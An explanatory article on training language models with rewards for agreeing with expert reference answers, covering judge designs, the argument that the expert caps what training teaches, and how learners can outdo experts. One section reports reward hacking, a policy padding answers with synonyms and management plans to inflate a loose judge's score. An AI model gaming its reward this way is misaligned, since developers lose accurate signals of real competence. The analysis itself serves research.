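# Expert reference answers as a limit on what training can teach

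## How models are trained to match an expert's answer

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, acquire most of their knowledge by learning to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then usually train them further by reinforcement learning. The model answers questions, each answer receives a numerical score (the reward), and the training software adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. A program can score the answer to a sum by checking the result, but it cannot check a treatment plan or a legal opinion in the same way. For such questions, developers commonly have an expert write an answer beforehand and reward the model for agreeing with it.

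The expert's text is the *reference answer*, and the expert is the *reference author*. The model in training is the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The *judge* is the program, often a second language model, that compares the policy's answer with the reference and returns a score. An *agreement reward* is a score that is highest when the two match. Agreement rewards may have a *ceiling*, a level of competence above which better answers no longer raise the reward.

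### The training loop

One round of training begins with a question and its reference answer. The policy answers the question several times, and because it draws each answer at random from its own probabilities, the answers differ. The judge scores each of them against the reference. An update then shifts the policy's probabilities towards the answers that scored well, and the next round begins. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, write the goal of this procedure as

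$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,a)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r_\phi(x,a,y)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is a question, $a$ is its reference answer, and $D$ is the collection of such pairs. The policy has parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ is the probability distribution it gives over possible answers to $x$. An answer sampled from that distribution is $y$. The judge, with parameters $\phi$, takes all three texts and returns a score $r_\phi(x,a,y)$ between 0 and 1. The $\mathbb{E}$ signs denote averages, so $J$ is the average score over the questions in the collection and the policy's sampled answers. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make $J$ as large as possible. An answer's truth or usefulness affects $J$ only through $r_\phi$.

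The update follows from the slope of $J$:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,a)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r_\phi(x,a,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

The last factor is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the answer $y$ more probable, and the reward sets how far to move. Su and colleagues first adjust each score by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the batch standard deviation. If a batch of four answers scores 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the adjusted scores are about 1.73 for the first answer and −0.58 for each of the others. Training then makes the first answer more probable and the other three less probable. If all four receive the same score, the adjusted scores are all zero and the reward doesn't move the parameters. A small penalty for drifting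 from the starting model limits the damage from a biased judge.

The judge in this set-up receives only the last step of the policy's response, so the policy can reason in any way that leads to the expert's answer. This is the main difference from *supervised fine-tuning*, the older method in which the model learns to reproduce the expert's text.

### Three ways of scoring agreement

OpenAI's *Graders*, documentation for a training service the company is retiring, lists the usual ways to compare an answer with a reference: exact string matching, text similarity scores, and grading by a second model. Microsoft's *reinforcement fine tuning* guide also describes string checks and similarity scores.

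OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes training o4-mini on 100 short medical cases, each with a reference answer of a few words. One reference answer is "continue unfractionated heparin", heparin being a drug against blood clots. During training, the model instead answered "begin warfarin therapy and continue unfractionated heparin" for at least five days, until a blood test shows that the warfarin has taken effect. OpenAI had asked for exactly one phrase and regarded the rest as padding. As a treatment plan, though, the longer answer includes the expert's advice and adds a second drug and a rule for how long to overlap the two.

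*Exact match* gives 1 if the two strings are identical and 0 otherwise, so the longer plan scores 0. A looser version gives 1 whenever the answer contains the reference, so the longer plan scores 1. However, "discontinue unfractionated heparin" also scores 1 because it contains the reference letter for letter, even though it gives the opposite advice.

*Text similarity* gives partial credit. A simple measure, the Jaccard similarity, divides the number of distinct words the two texts share by the number of distinct words in both texts combined. The longer plan shares three words with the reference out of about twenty, so it scores roughly 0.15, while "discontinue unfractionated heparin" shares two out of four and scores 0.5. The fuzzy measure in OpenAI's example, by contrast, ignores surplus words and would give the longer plan full marks. Neither measure takes the meaning of the words into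 account.

A *model judge* does, at least in principle. Su and colleagues give a language model the question, the last step of the response and the reference, and instruct it to output YES if the answers match exactly and NO if they do not match or if anything is unclear. Under a strict reading of these instructions, the longer plan gets a NO. OpenAI's judge instead sorts each answer into one of six levels of clinical closeness to the reference. That level counts for 90% of the score, and similarity of spelling counts for the other 10%. The longer plan would score about 0.92 if the judge decided it was the same concept as the reference, and about 0.43 if the judge decided it was the right family of drugs but the wrong variant.

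The three methods also had different effects on training. With the string-based reward, learning stalled. An earlier model judge with a looser marking scheme led to *reward hacking*, in which the policy raises its score without getting better at the task. Scores rose by as much as 20 to 30 percentage points because the policy had learned to pad its answers with synonyms, doses and whole management plans. Training with the stricter judge raised scores by about five points, as measured by that same judge, but OpenAI noticed that the judge marked down some longer correct answers.

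### Why developers use references at all

The simplest reason is that most questions lack an automatic checker. Exam questions have settled answers, but Su and colleagues found that only 60.3% of the mathematical ones had a single numerical answer that fixed rules could verify. Across a wider range of subjects, the share was 45.4%. Expert answers are often available for questions that have no checker, and *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) describes the fields naturally suited to such training as those "where good answers are easier to collect than to score".

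A model judge can also grade answers without a reference, but it is then easier to fool. It has to work out the right answer unaided or rely on how convincing the response looks, and a policy in training will find responses that look convincing. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used such a judge to train small models on school mathematics, under conditions that deliberately kept them weak. By the end, the judge passed 94% of answers when about 20% were right. A control run that rewarded exact matches with the known solutions showed no such inflation. Developers can also use reward models, which are trained in advance to predict a quality score, but *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) rates them the most susceptible to hacking of the usual sources of reward.

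References also help with less clear-cut tasks. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had eleven models pick the better of two responses to everyday instructions and compared their choices with those of human annotators. The judges agreed with the humans 79.1% of the time when they had a reference and 73.7% when they didn't. Weak judges gained the most, while the strongest, Llama-3.1-70B, improved only from 85.6% to 85.9%. This suggests that a reference helps most when its author knows more than the judge. A version of Llama-3-8B trained with a reference-guided judge scored 58.7 on Arena-Hard, a test of instruction-following, compared with 53.8 when the judge had no reference and 52 to 53 with text-similarity rewards. The training used pairs of better and worse responses instead of the loop above. The references came from stronger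 language models and hardly ever from human experts, so the study is weaker evidence about expert answers than about how references help a judge.

### Extending the method beyond mathematics and code

Until recently, reinforcement learning against known answers was mostly used for mathematics and programming. Su and colleagues tried to extend it to medicine, law, economics and other fields. They took 638,000 college-level exam questions with expert-written answers, removed the multiple-choice options so that the policy had to answer in its own words, and held back 6,000 questions for testing. A second collection covered school mathematics. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and each run used 30,000 training questions. They tried three kinds of judge: simple string rules, the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and their own 7-billion-parameter model trained on the large judge's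 verdicts. The model judges could return a graded score, which was the probability they gave to a verdict of "match".

| What the policy learned from | Mathematics (%) | Multi-subject (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 43.4 | 15.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the references | 45.7 | 23.1 |
| Reward if the answer contains the reference | 57.2 | 24.2 |
| Reward for word overlap (Jaccard) | 41.7 | 20.3 |
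| Qwen2.5-72B judge, graded score | 62.3 | 30.3 |
| Own 7B judge, graded score | 62.2 | 31.2 |

The best multi-subject result is about twice the starting point and above the 22.6% that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model about ten times larger, scored without this training. Word overlap did worse than the cruder containment rule and left the policy slightly weaker at mathematics than before training. On the multi-subject questions, graded scores beat yes-or-no verdicts in the runs shown here, though with another training algorithm the 7B judge did equally well either way. In mathematics, the two kinds of score performed about equally well. The gap between rules and model judges widened with more data. As the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, multi-subject accuracy fell from 26.2% to 16.9% under the containment rule but rose from 30.8% to 35.0% under the 7B judge.

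Accuracy in these figures is the share of test answers that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged to match the reference. The same model supplied the verdicts for training, directly or through the smaller judge, so the figures may overstate the accuracy of policies trained on those verdicts. Su and colleagues checked the marking against GPT-4o, a model from another developer, and found very high agreement (a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, above 0.86 in both collections). But both models used the same reference, so their agreement shows that the comparison is easy to repeat but doesn't show whether the expert was right. The figures also don't show whether any of the two thirds of answers judged not to match were sound but different from the reference.

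### How accurately judges apply a reference

In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested the judges. They collected 1,000 reasoning questions with reference answers, paired each with one correct and one incorrect response, and had at least two people label every response. Guessing would score 50%. The best judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored 95.85%, and several others came within a point or two. Small models such as Llama-3.2-3B (60.95%) and a widely used rule-based checker (66.95%) did far worse. The 7B judge from *Crossing the Reward Bridge* scored 94%.

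Taking the reference away cost most judges between 5 and 19 points. Qwen3-32B, for one, dropped from 95.8% to 78.9%.

A harder set of 1,000 responses contains only cases on which five strong models had split three to two. The top score there was 87.9%. GPT-4o scored 72.6%, only slightly above the 70.9% that a judge would get by rejecting every response. Many of the mistakes that Yan and colleagues describe are failures to recognize equivalent answers, such as a list of values in a different order or an algebraic expression that the policy had left unsimplified. When they trained a small model with different judges, accurate judges clearly improved its scores on mathematics tests, but weak ones could leave it worse than before.

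Strong judges apply short, definite references well. Yan and colleagues left out proofs and open-ended questions, so their test doesn't show whether judges can also apply longer expert answers, such as a treatment plan. Even on short answers, judges were less accurate at comparing meanings than at comparing specific strings (85% versus 93% for GPT-4o).

In most of this work, developers instruct the judge to apply the reference faithfully. The judge prompt in *SAGE* (2026), a system that generates training questions for search agents, forbids the judge to "argue for any answer different than" the listed ones. Shi and colleagues told their judge to discourage content that goes beyond the reference. There are exceptions, such as the prompt in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which lets the judge prefer the model's answer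 to the reference. Strictness does little harm when the model being trained knows less than the expert, because most departures from the reference are then mistakes. That reasoning does not cover cases where the model's answer is better than the expert's.

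## The argument that the expert's answer sets the limit

A strict judge marks down answers that depart from the reference, whether they are worse than the expert's or better. From this, several researchers have concluded that the expert's competence limits what agreement rewards can teach. The argument has five steps:

1. The reward is highest when the policy's answer agrees with the reference answer.
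2. Some questions have answers that are better than the reference.
3. A better answer differs from the reference.
4. A better answer therefore earns no more than a copy of the reference, and often earns less.
5. Training makes high-scoring answers more probable, so it moves the policy towards the expert's answer and away from the better one.

In the notation of the training loop, step 1 says that $r(x,a,y) \le r(x,a,a)$ for every answer $y$. A better answer $b$ therefore cannot outscore a copy of $a$, but it may tie. Ties and losses affect training differently. Suppose the policy only ever gives two answers, the copy with probability $p$ and the better answer with probability $1-p$, and that a single parameter $\theta$ sets $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The slope of the average reward is then

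$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)\,\big[\,r(x,a,a) - r(x,a,b)\,\big]$$

If the judge gives both answers full marks, the slope is zero and the reward doesn't change the policy. If the judge deducts anything from the better answer, the slope is positive and training raises $p$ until the policy nearly always copies the expert's answer or the penalty for drifting from the starting model stops the increase. A larger deduction makes the pull towards copying stronger. OpenAI's medical judge would give the expert's phrase 1.00 and the longer heparin plan about 0.92 or 0.43, depending on how it classed the plan. The pull towards the expert's phrase would be about seven times stronger if the plan scored 0.43 than if it scored 0.92.

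Step 3 holds only if the better answer differs in something the judge compares. Su and colleagues give their judge only the last step of a response, so clearer reasoning does not affect the score.

Step 1 is a claim about how the judge behaves. It holds by construction for exact matching and similarity scores. *VCap* (2026) makes the same point about image captions, where such rewards are highest when a caption contains exactly the facts in the reference. With a model judge, whether the claim holds depends on the instructions. In one prompt, *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) instructs the judge to use the reference as a benchmark and rate an answer from 1 to 10 "based on how well it compares to the reference response". A judge could follow that instruction by giving a 10 to both a copy of the reference and a better answer, or by giving the better answer a 10 and the copy an 8. In the second case,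 the argument fails at step 1.

### The arithmetic of yes-or-no questions

Suppose a reference author gets 80 of every 100 yes-or-no questions right, and the judge gives 1 for each answer that matches the author's and 0 for each that doesn't. A policy that copies the author scores 1.00. A policy that is always right scores 0.80, because it contradicts the author on the 20 questions the author got wrong.

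| Policy | Right answers out of 100 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the expert | 80 | 1.00 |
| Copies the expert but corrects half of the mistakes | 90 | 0.90 |
| Is always right | 100 | 0.80 |
| Is right 80% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the expert's | 80 | 0.68 |
| Guesses | 50 | 0.50 |

The figure is 0.68 because the policy and the expert are both right on 64 questions and both wrong on 4, and two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match.

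Once a policy copies the expert perfectly, each mistake it corrects adds one right answer and lowers the average reward by 0.01. But the reward does rise with accuracy for a policy whose mistakes have nothing to do with the expert's. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a general formula, which it applies to people who check a model's answers:

$$r = s\,\theta + \alpha\,(1-\theta)$$

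Here $\theta$ is the model's true accuracy, $s$ is the probability that the human marks a right answer as right, $\alpha$ is the probability that the human marks a wrong answer as right, and $r$ is the resulting score. For the expert in the example, $s$ is 0.8 and $\alpha$ is 0.2, so $r = 0.2 + 0.6\,\theta$. Every gain in accuracy raises the score, from 0.50 for guessing to 0.68 for a policy as accurate as the expert and 0.80 for one that is never wrong.

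The damage comes from the remaining 0.20, which a policy can earn only by predicting where the expert will go wrong. It can predict systematic errors, which recur on recognizable kinds of question, but not random ones.

When the expert got a question wrong, training can make a policy lose a right answer it already favours. If the policy gives the right answer in three attempts out of four and the expert's wrong answer in the other, the scores are 0, 0, 0 and 1. If the training software adjusts the scores within that group of four, the update makes the right answer less probable and the wrong one more probable. A policy that gives the right answer all four times receives four equal scores, so the reward doesn't change it and it keeps the right answer.

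### When a better answer exists

For some questions, no answer can be better than the reference. If the question is 17 × 23 and the reference is 391, a policy can match the expert but cannot beat the expert. Developers are then limited to questions that an expert can answer correctly, so the policy gets no direct practice on the ones where it might overtake the expert. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) mentions the toxicity of molecules as a case where even experts may have no explicit rule for making predictions. A chemist writing a reference answer for an untested molecule can only estimate. The developer must then leave the question out or accept a reference that may be wrong, in which case the arithmetic above applies.

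Developers can slightly widen the range of questions they can use by asking experts for less than a full answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers problems that span several specialisms, where no single expert can identify the right answer but each can say whether it lies in their own field. For example, a heart specialist can rule out heart conditions without knowing the correct diagnosis. The paper shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from many of these partial judgments and how to train on them. Both methods still depend on the specialists being right about their own fields.

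For other questions, answers vary in quality, and the expert's answer limits how good an answer training can teach. Suppose a lawyer summarizes a lease for a tenant, listing four obligations that matter and overlooking a fifth. A policy that lists all five has written a better summary. If the judge divides the number of obligations the two summaries share by the number of distinct obligations across both, the policy's summary scores 4/5, or 0.80. A summary that omits one of the lawyer's four scores 3/4, or 0.75. Matching the lawyer's list exactly would score 1, so adding the missed obligation lowers the score by 0.20, almost as much as the 0.25 lost by omitting one. A summary that lists the lawyer's four and invents a fifth also scores 0.80.

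Developers can partly choose between these limits. OpenAI reduced treatment advice to a phrase of a few words, and Su and colleagues picked exam questions with settled answers. Short, definite references are easier to compare reliably and leave less room for an answer to be better than the reference. But training no longer rewards whatever made a longer answer valuable, such as a rule for how long to overlap two drugs.

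Sometimes "better than the reference" has no fixed meaning. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes tasks that have one true label per item from tasks in which the true label may differ between annotators, such as deciding whether a text is hate speech. If two annotators disagree about a joke and each applies their own standard correctly, departing from one annotator's label does not by itself make a policy more accurate. Training with that annotator's labels fits the policy to that annotator's standard. Whether this holds the policy back depends on whose standard the developer wanted, which can't be determined from the labels.

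### What the ceiling limits

Researchers can mean different things by a "ceiling". The expert's answer could limit the reward, the test score or the policy's ability. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true when another is false.

If step 1 holds, the scoring rule itself puts a ceiling on the *reward*, and no experiment is needed to show that nothing can outscore a copy of the reference. A reward can also level off when step 1 fails. In *Writing-RL* (2025), a judge compared each of the policy's texts with a reference text and rewarded the policy when it preferred the policy's text, so the policy could gain by surpassing the reference. With weak, fixed references, however, the reward soon saturated and progress stalled. Once a policy beats the reference every time, its good texts and its better ones get the same score. With the best references, the policy won so rarely at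 first that training became unstable.

#### Test scores

Developers often test a model against expert answers too, which limits what the test can measure. *TamilEOT* (2026), a study of software that detects when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking, estimates that its test labels are 97.1% accurate. A model could score much higher than that only by reproducing some of the labellers' mistakes. The best model scored 86.13%, so it had not yet reached this limit. The estimate itself is based on only 197 clips, which one person listened to.

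Wrong labels can also cause correct answers to be marked wrong when a model's accuracy is far below 100%. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that the best model's accuracy on ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult images, was 42.5% with the original labels and rose when corrected labels were also accepted. Some caution is warranted because this scoring kept the original labels and only added accepted answers, so no model's score could fall.

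Where experts disagree, even a good expert gets a poor score. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, treat each expert as a biased coin that lands on the majority's answer with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.9, an expert has a 99% chance of matching the majority on at least 80 of 100 questions. If it is 0.6, the chance is about 1 in 60,000. They checked the model on chest X-rays, using reference labels from five radiologists to test three others. The three were about 95% accurate when the five were unanimous, and about 63% accurate when the five split three to two, close to the predicted 60%.

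On some of these split cases, language models outscored the radiologists. For medical devices visible in the X-ray, the radiologists' F1, a measure that combines missed findings and false alarms, dropped from 0.98 on unanimous cases to 0.72 on split ones, while the models stayed at around 0.76. These scores don't establish that the models read the split cases better, because a different panel of five might have voted three to two the other way. The coin model also describes only experts who vote like the panel, so a model that had learned to predict the panel's majority could score well above every radiologist, whether or not the majority was right.

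Agreement scores can nevertheless reveal a model that is more accurate than the experts, under certain assumptions. Xu and colleagues distinguish a model's accuracy against the truth from its agreement with human labels, and say that many benchmarks have confused the two. They then use the experts' agreement with each other to put an upper bound on the experts' average accuracy:

$$\text{average expert accuracy} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} P(\ell_i = \ell_j)}$$

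Here $K$ is the number of experts and $P(\ell_i=\ell_j)$ is the probability that experts $i$ and $j$ give the same answer, which is 1 when $i$ and $j$ are the same person. The model's agreement with the experts' majority answer gives a lower bound on the model's accuracy. If the model's lower bound is above the experts' upper bound, the model is more accurate than the average expert.

Suppose three experts are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and make unrelated mistakes. Any two of them agree 68% of the time, so the upper bound is $\sqrt{(3 + 6 \times 0.68)/9}$, or about 0.887. Their majority answer is right 89.6% of the time, so a model that is always right agrees with it at that rate, which is just above the bound. With enough questions, the method would certify this model as better than the average expert, even though the model would agree with a single expert only 80% of the time.

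The lower bound assumes that when the majority is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the majority's wrong one. A policy that copies the majority breaks this assumption and scores 1.00, so the method would wrongly certify it. Agreement rewards encourage this copying, so the certificate is least trustworthy for a policy trained on answers from the same experts.

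#### What the policy learns

A capped reward limits what the *policy* learns only if the policy can predict the expert's answers, mistakes included, and training continues until it does. The claim that the expert sets the limit has a long history in the study of human labels. For *Rule Writing or Annotation*, seven people marked the basic noun phrases in sentences. Their scores against an established standard ranged from 83.86 to 92.92, and a program that learned from any one person's markings scored close to that person. The paper calls the person's score an effective upper bound on the program's. The close scores are consistent with that reading, but they don't prove that no program could have done better with the same markings.

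More recently, *REALM* (2026) defines an annotator's expertise as the probability that a label is correct, like the 80% in the example above, and warns that ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model the errors of weak annotators. But *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) reports models that outperformed every expert they learned from when the experts made different mistakes. A model can therefore sometimes exceed the level of the individual answers in its training data.

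A mathematical version of the ceiling on the policy comes from Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. Their method, SPIN, has no judge. In each round, the current model answers questions from a collection that already contains example answers. The next version learns to raise the probability of the examples relative to the model's own answers, and then takes over as the current model. Chen and colleagues prove that this process comes to rest only when the model gives each answer exactly as often as it occurs in the distribution behind the examples. Under some further assumptions, one round changes the probabilities as follows:

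$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; p_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Here $p_t$ is the model after $t$ rounds, $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution behind the example answers, and a larger $\lambda$ makes the steps smaller. Each round raises the probability of answers the model gives less often than the examples do, and lowers the probability of answers it gives more often, however good they are. Suppose a question has two answers, and 20% of human experts give the better one while the model gives it 60% of the time. With $\lambda = 2$, the model's rate of giving the better answer drops to 38% after one round and 28% after two, and it continues towards 20%.

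Rewarding agreement with reference answers from the same experts would favor the popular answer even more. A policy that always gives the popular answer scores 0.80 on average, while one that mixes the two answers in the experts' proportions scores 0.68, so training would push the better answer's share toward zero. If the popular answer were the better one, the same reward would make the policy more reliable than a typical expert.

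Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target distribution from humans "inherently imposes a ceiling" on the model's performance, and they suggest a target that changes over time as a way past it. Their experiments don't test the ceiling directly. The model's average score on six public benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, and the gains shrank towards zero from round to round. That fits the theory, but the benchmarks measure whether the model answers other questions correctly, not how closely it matches the examples. The example conversations also came from OpenAI's models, although the paper describes its data as human, so we can infer little from the plateau about the level of human experts.

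### Silver and Sutton on prejudgement

The best-known recent statement of the argument comes from David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without human games, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues had made a cautious version of the claim in the paper that introduced AlphaGo Zero, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. They wrote that even reliable expert data "may impose a ceiling" on systems that learn to replicate experts' decisions.

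Silver and Sutton extended the claim to language models in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025). They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert decides whether an action is good without seeing its consequences. This "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling", they argue, because the system cannot discover strategies whose value the human fails to appreciate. Later they drop the "usually" and write that systems built on human data "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". Their argument concerns the reward, and it is not enough to support this broader claim about everything a system might learn.

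Their main example is an expert who looks at the system's action and then rates it. A reference author is in a weaker position because they write the answer before the policy produces anything. A doctor who would never have thought of a treatment may still see its merits when reading about it and rate it highly. With a fixed reference, the doctor never sees the treatment, so it earns full marks only if the judge can recognize its merits without the doctor's help.

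Silver and Sutton also use a thought experiment about expert answers. They suggest that a system trained on the thoughts and expert answers of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits in nature. With answers from 1,000 years ago, it might have appealed to God, from 300 years ago to Newton's mechanics, and from 50 years ago to quantum mechanics. In each case, the system would have adopted the assumptions that experts of the period shared. Adding more experts from the same period would not have helped, because they would have made the same mistakes.

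Newton's mechanics shows how such a penalty would work. Mercury's orbit slowly rotates, and Newtonian calculations of the rate fall short by about 43 seconds of arc per century, a gap that Einstein's general relativity later explained. If nineteenth-century astronomers had written the reference answers, a policy that gave the correct rate would have scored lower than one that repeated theirs. But the two theories' predictions for a falling stone or a cannonball differ by far less than any judge would notice, so a policy that knew relativity would have matched almost every reference in a physics course and earned nearly the full average reward. The penalty would have applied only to the few questions on which the theories visibly disagree, which are also the ones where the policy's extra knowledge matters.

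The thought experiment combines this problem with the question of where the better answer would come from. Silver and Sutton argue that physics moved beyond each way of thinking through hypotheses, experiments and observations, and they want systems to learn from measured consequences for the same reason. The five-step argument is about whether training would preserve a better answer that the policy already produces some of the time. A policy from 1700 might never have produced an answer based on relativity, so even a judge who welcomed departures from the reference might have had no such answer to reward.

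## How a learner can outdo the expert it is trained to match

A policy rewarded only for matching an expert can still become more accurate than the expert, because it can learn the expert's systematic errors but not the random ones. If a doctor applies an outdated rule to every patient it seems to fit, a policy trained on that doctor's answers can learn the rule. But nothing in a question shows when the doctor will be careless or misread a line, so the policy can't learn to repeat those mistakes on new questions.

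### The most common answer earns the most

Suppose many experts could have written the reference answer to a question $x$, and let $q(y\mid x)$ be the share of them who would have written $y$. With exact matching, the answer $y$ earns 1 with probability $q(y\mid x)$ and 0 otherwise. The policy's average reward on this question is therefore

$$J_x(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,q(y\mid x) \;\le\; \max_y\, q(y\mid x)$$

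The sum is an average of the experts' shares, weighted by the policy's probabilities, so it can't exceed the largest share. The policy reaches that maximum by always giving the answer that experts give most often.

Suppose 60% of experts give the right answer and the other 40% are split evenly among ten wrong ones. A policy that always gives the right answer will match a randomly chosen expert 60% of the time, while a policy that gives each answer as often as the experts do will match only about 38% of the time. Training that rewards matches therefore favours the policy that is always right, even though many of the experts are wrong. The right answer doesn't need a majority for this to work. It could come from only 30% of experts, as long as each wrong answer is less common.

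Shared misconceptions change the result. Suppose that on 15 questions out of 100, 60% of experts give the same wrong answer and 40% give the right one, while the other 85 questions are like the example above. The best-scoring policy now gets 85 questions right and earns an average reward of 0.60, while a policy that is always right earns 0.57. The typical expert gets only 57 questions right, so the best-scoring policy is still far more accurate than the experts, but correcting its last 15 answers would lower its reward.

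Developers usually have only one reference answer per question, so the policy can learn the most common answer only by treating similar questions alike. If training repeats the same questions many times, the policy can instead memorize individual answers, including any mistakes. The result also depends on exact matching. For example, if the answers are numbers and the judge deducts the squared distance from the reference, the answer that scores best on average is the mean of the experts' answers, which may be a number that no expert wrote.

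#### Clinicians and formulas

Psychologists found this effect long before language models existed. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists, who had each used personality-test profiles to rate 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula, a weighted sum of the 11 scores in the profile, to predict that psychologist's ratings. He fitted the formulas without using the patients' actual diagnoses, then checked both the psychologists and the formulas against those diagnoses.

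The average psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the average formula's correlated 0.31. The improvement was small, but 25 of the 29 formulas did better than the psychologist they were modeled on. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest, 79% still did better.

An equation in the paper separates what a formula gains from what it loses:

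$$r_m - r_a = G R_e (1 - R_s) \;-\; C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Here $r_m$ is the formula's correlation with the diagnoses and $r_a$ is the psychologist's. $R_s$ measures how closely the formula predicts the psychologist, $R_e$ how closely the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnoses, and $G$ how similar the formula is to that best sum. $C$ measures any valid insight the psychologist has that a weighted sum can't express. With the study's average values, the formula gains about 0.07 from being consistent (the first term), which is more than the roughly 0.05 it loses by leaving out that insight (the second term).

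Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave a correlation of 0.35, and a formula fitted to those averages gave 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so fitting a formula could improve little on the average. Neither method removes a mistake that the psychologists share. Goldberg quotes a warning from Cronbach and Gleser that a formula will also reproduce a poor strategy if the judges have "common misconceptions" about the information. A weighted sum fitted directly to the diagnoses reached 0.46, so even the pooled experts left some of the available information unused.

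Later work suggested that the formulas may not have owed their success to the psychologists at all. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that weighted sums with random weights also beat human judges, as long as each weight had the right sign. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* gives an admissions example in which an equally weighted sum of test scores, grades and the selectivity of the student's college had a correlation of 0.48 with later faculty ratings, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's judgment. On this account, the learner still outdid its teacher, but much of the improvement came from the form it brought to the training, which happened to suit the task.

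#### Chess players and their imitators

Chess is a cleaner test, because games against an opponent measure the learner's strength without consulting the players it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to predict the next character in transcripts of human games from the website Lichess. They capped the players' ratings at 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. The models never received the rules of chess or any reward for winning. Each then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish.

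The result depended on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable move. At a temperature of 1, the model draws moves in the proportions it has learned. Near 0, it almost always plays its most probable move. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500.

Zhang and colleagues prove that in their idealized setting a model that reproduces the experts' mix of answers exactly can't beat the best expert, because its performance is the average of theirs. At low temperature the model in effect takes a majority vote on each move. If weak players make different blunders in the same position, no single blunder gets many votes. An agreement reward has a similar effect during training because it shifts probability towards the most common answer. A policy trained on it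 therefore doesn't need a low temperature to benefit.

Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five points in some positions. This fits the idea that the vote removes occasional blunders.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because its training games were less diverse, and they found that stronger players varied less in the moves they chose in common positions. Voting can correct a player's error only when other players choose a different move. This explanation is plausible but not firmly established, because the study compared only three rating caps and most positions after the opening occur too rarely to measure variety. Zhang and colleagues also warn that removing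 errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

### Agreement rewards skill before it rewards imitation

The earlier formula for yes-or-no questions, with an expert who is right 80% of the time, extends to experts of any accuracy. If the policy is right with probability $p$ and the expert with probability $e$, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both are right or both are wrong is

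$$A = pe + (1-p)(1-e) = (1-e) + (2e-1)\,p$$

Each extra point of accuracy for the policy changes its agreement with the expert by $2e-1$ points, where $e$ is the expert's accuracy. The reward therefore rises with the policy's accuracy whenever the expert is right more than half the time, even if the policy is already more accurate than the expert.

| Expert's accuracy | Agreement if the policy is right 60% of the time | If it is right 90% of the time | If it is always right |
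|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

When the expert is right 60% of the time, raising the policy's accuracy from 60% to 90% adds only 0.06 to the reward, compared with 0.24 when the expert is right 90% of the time. A less accurate expert gives a weaker signal, so detecting an improvement takes more questions. When the expert is right only 40% of the time, the signal is reversed and training makes the policy worse.

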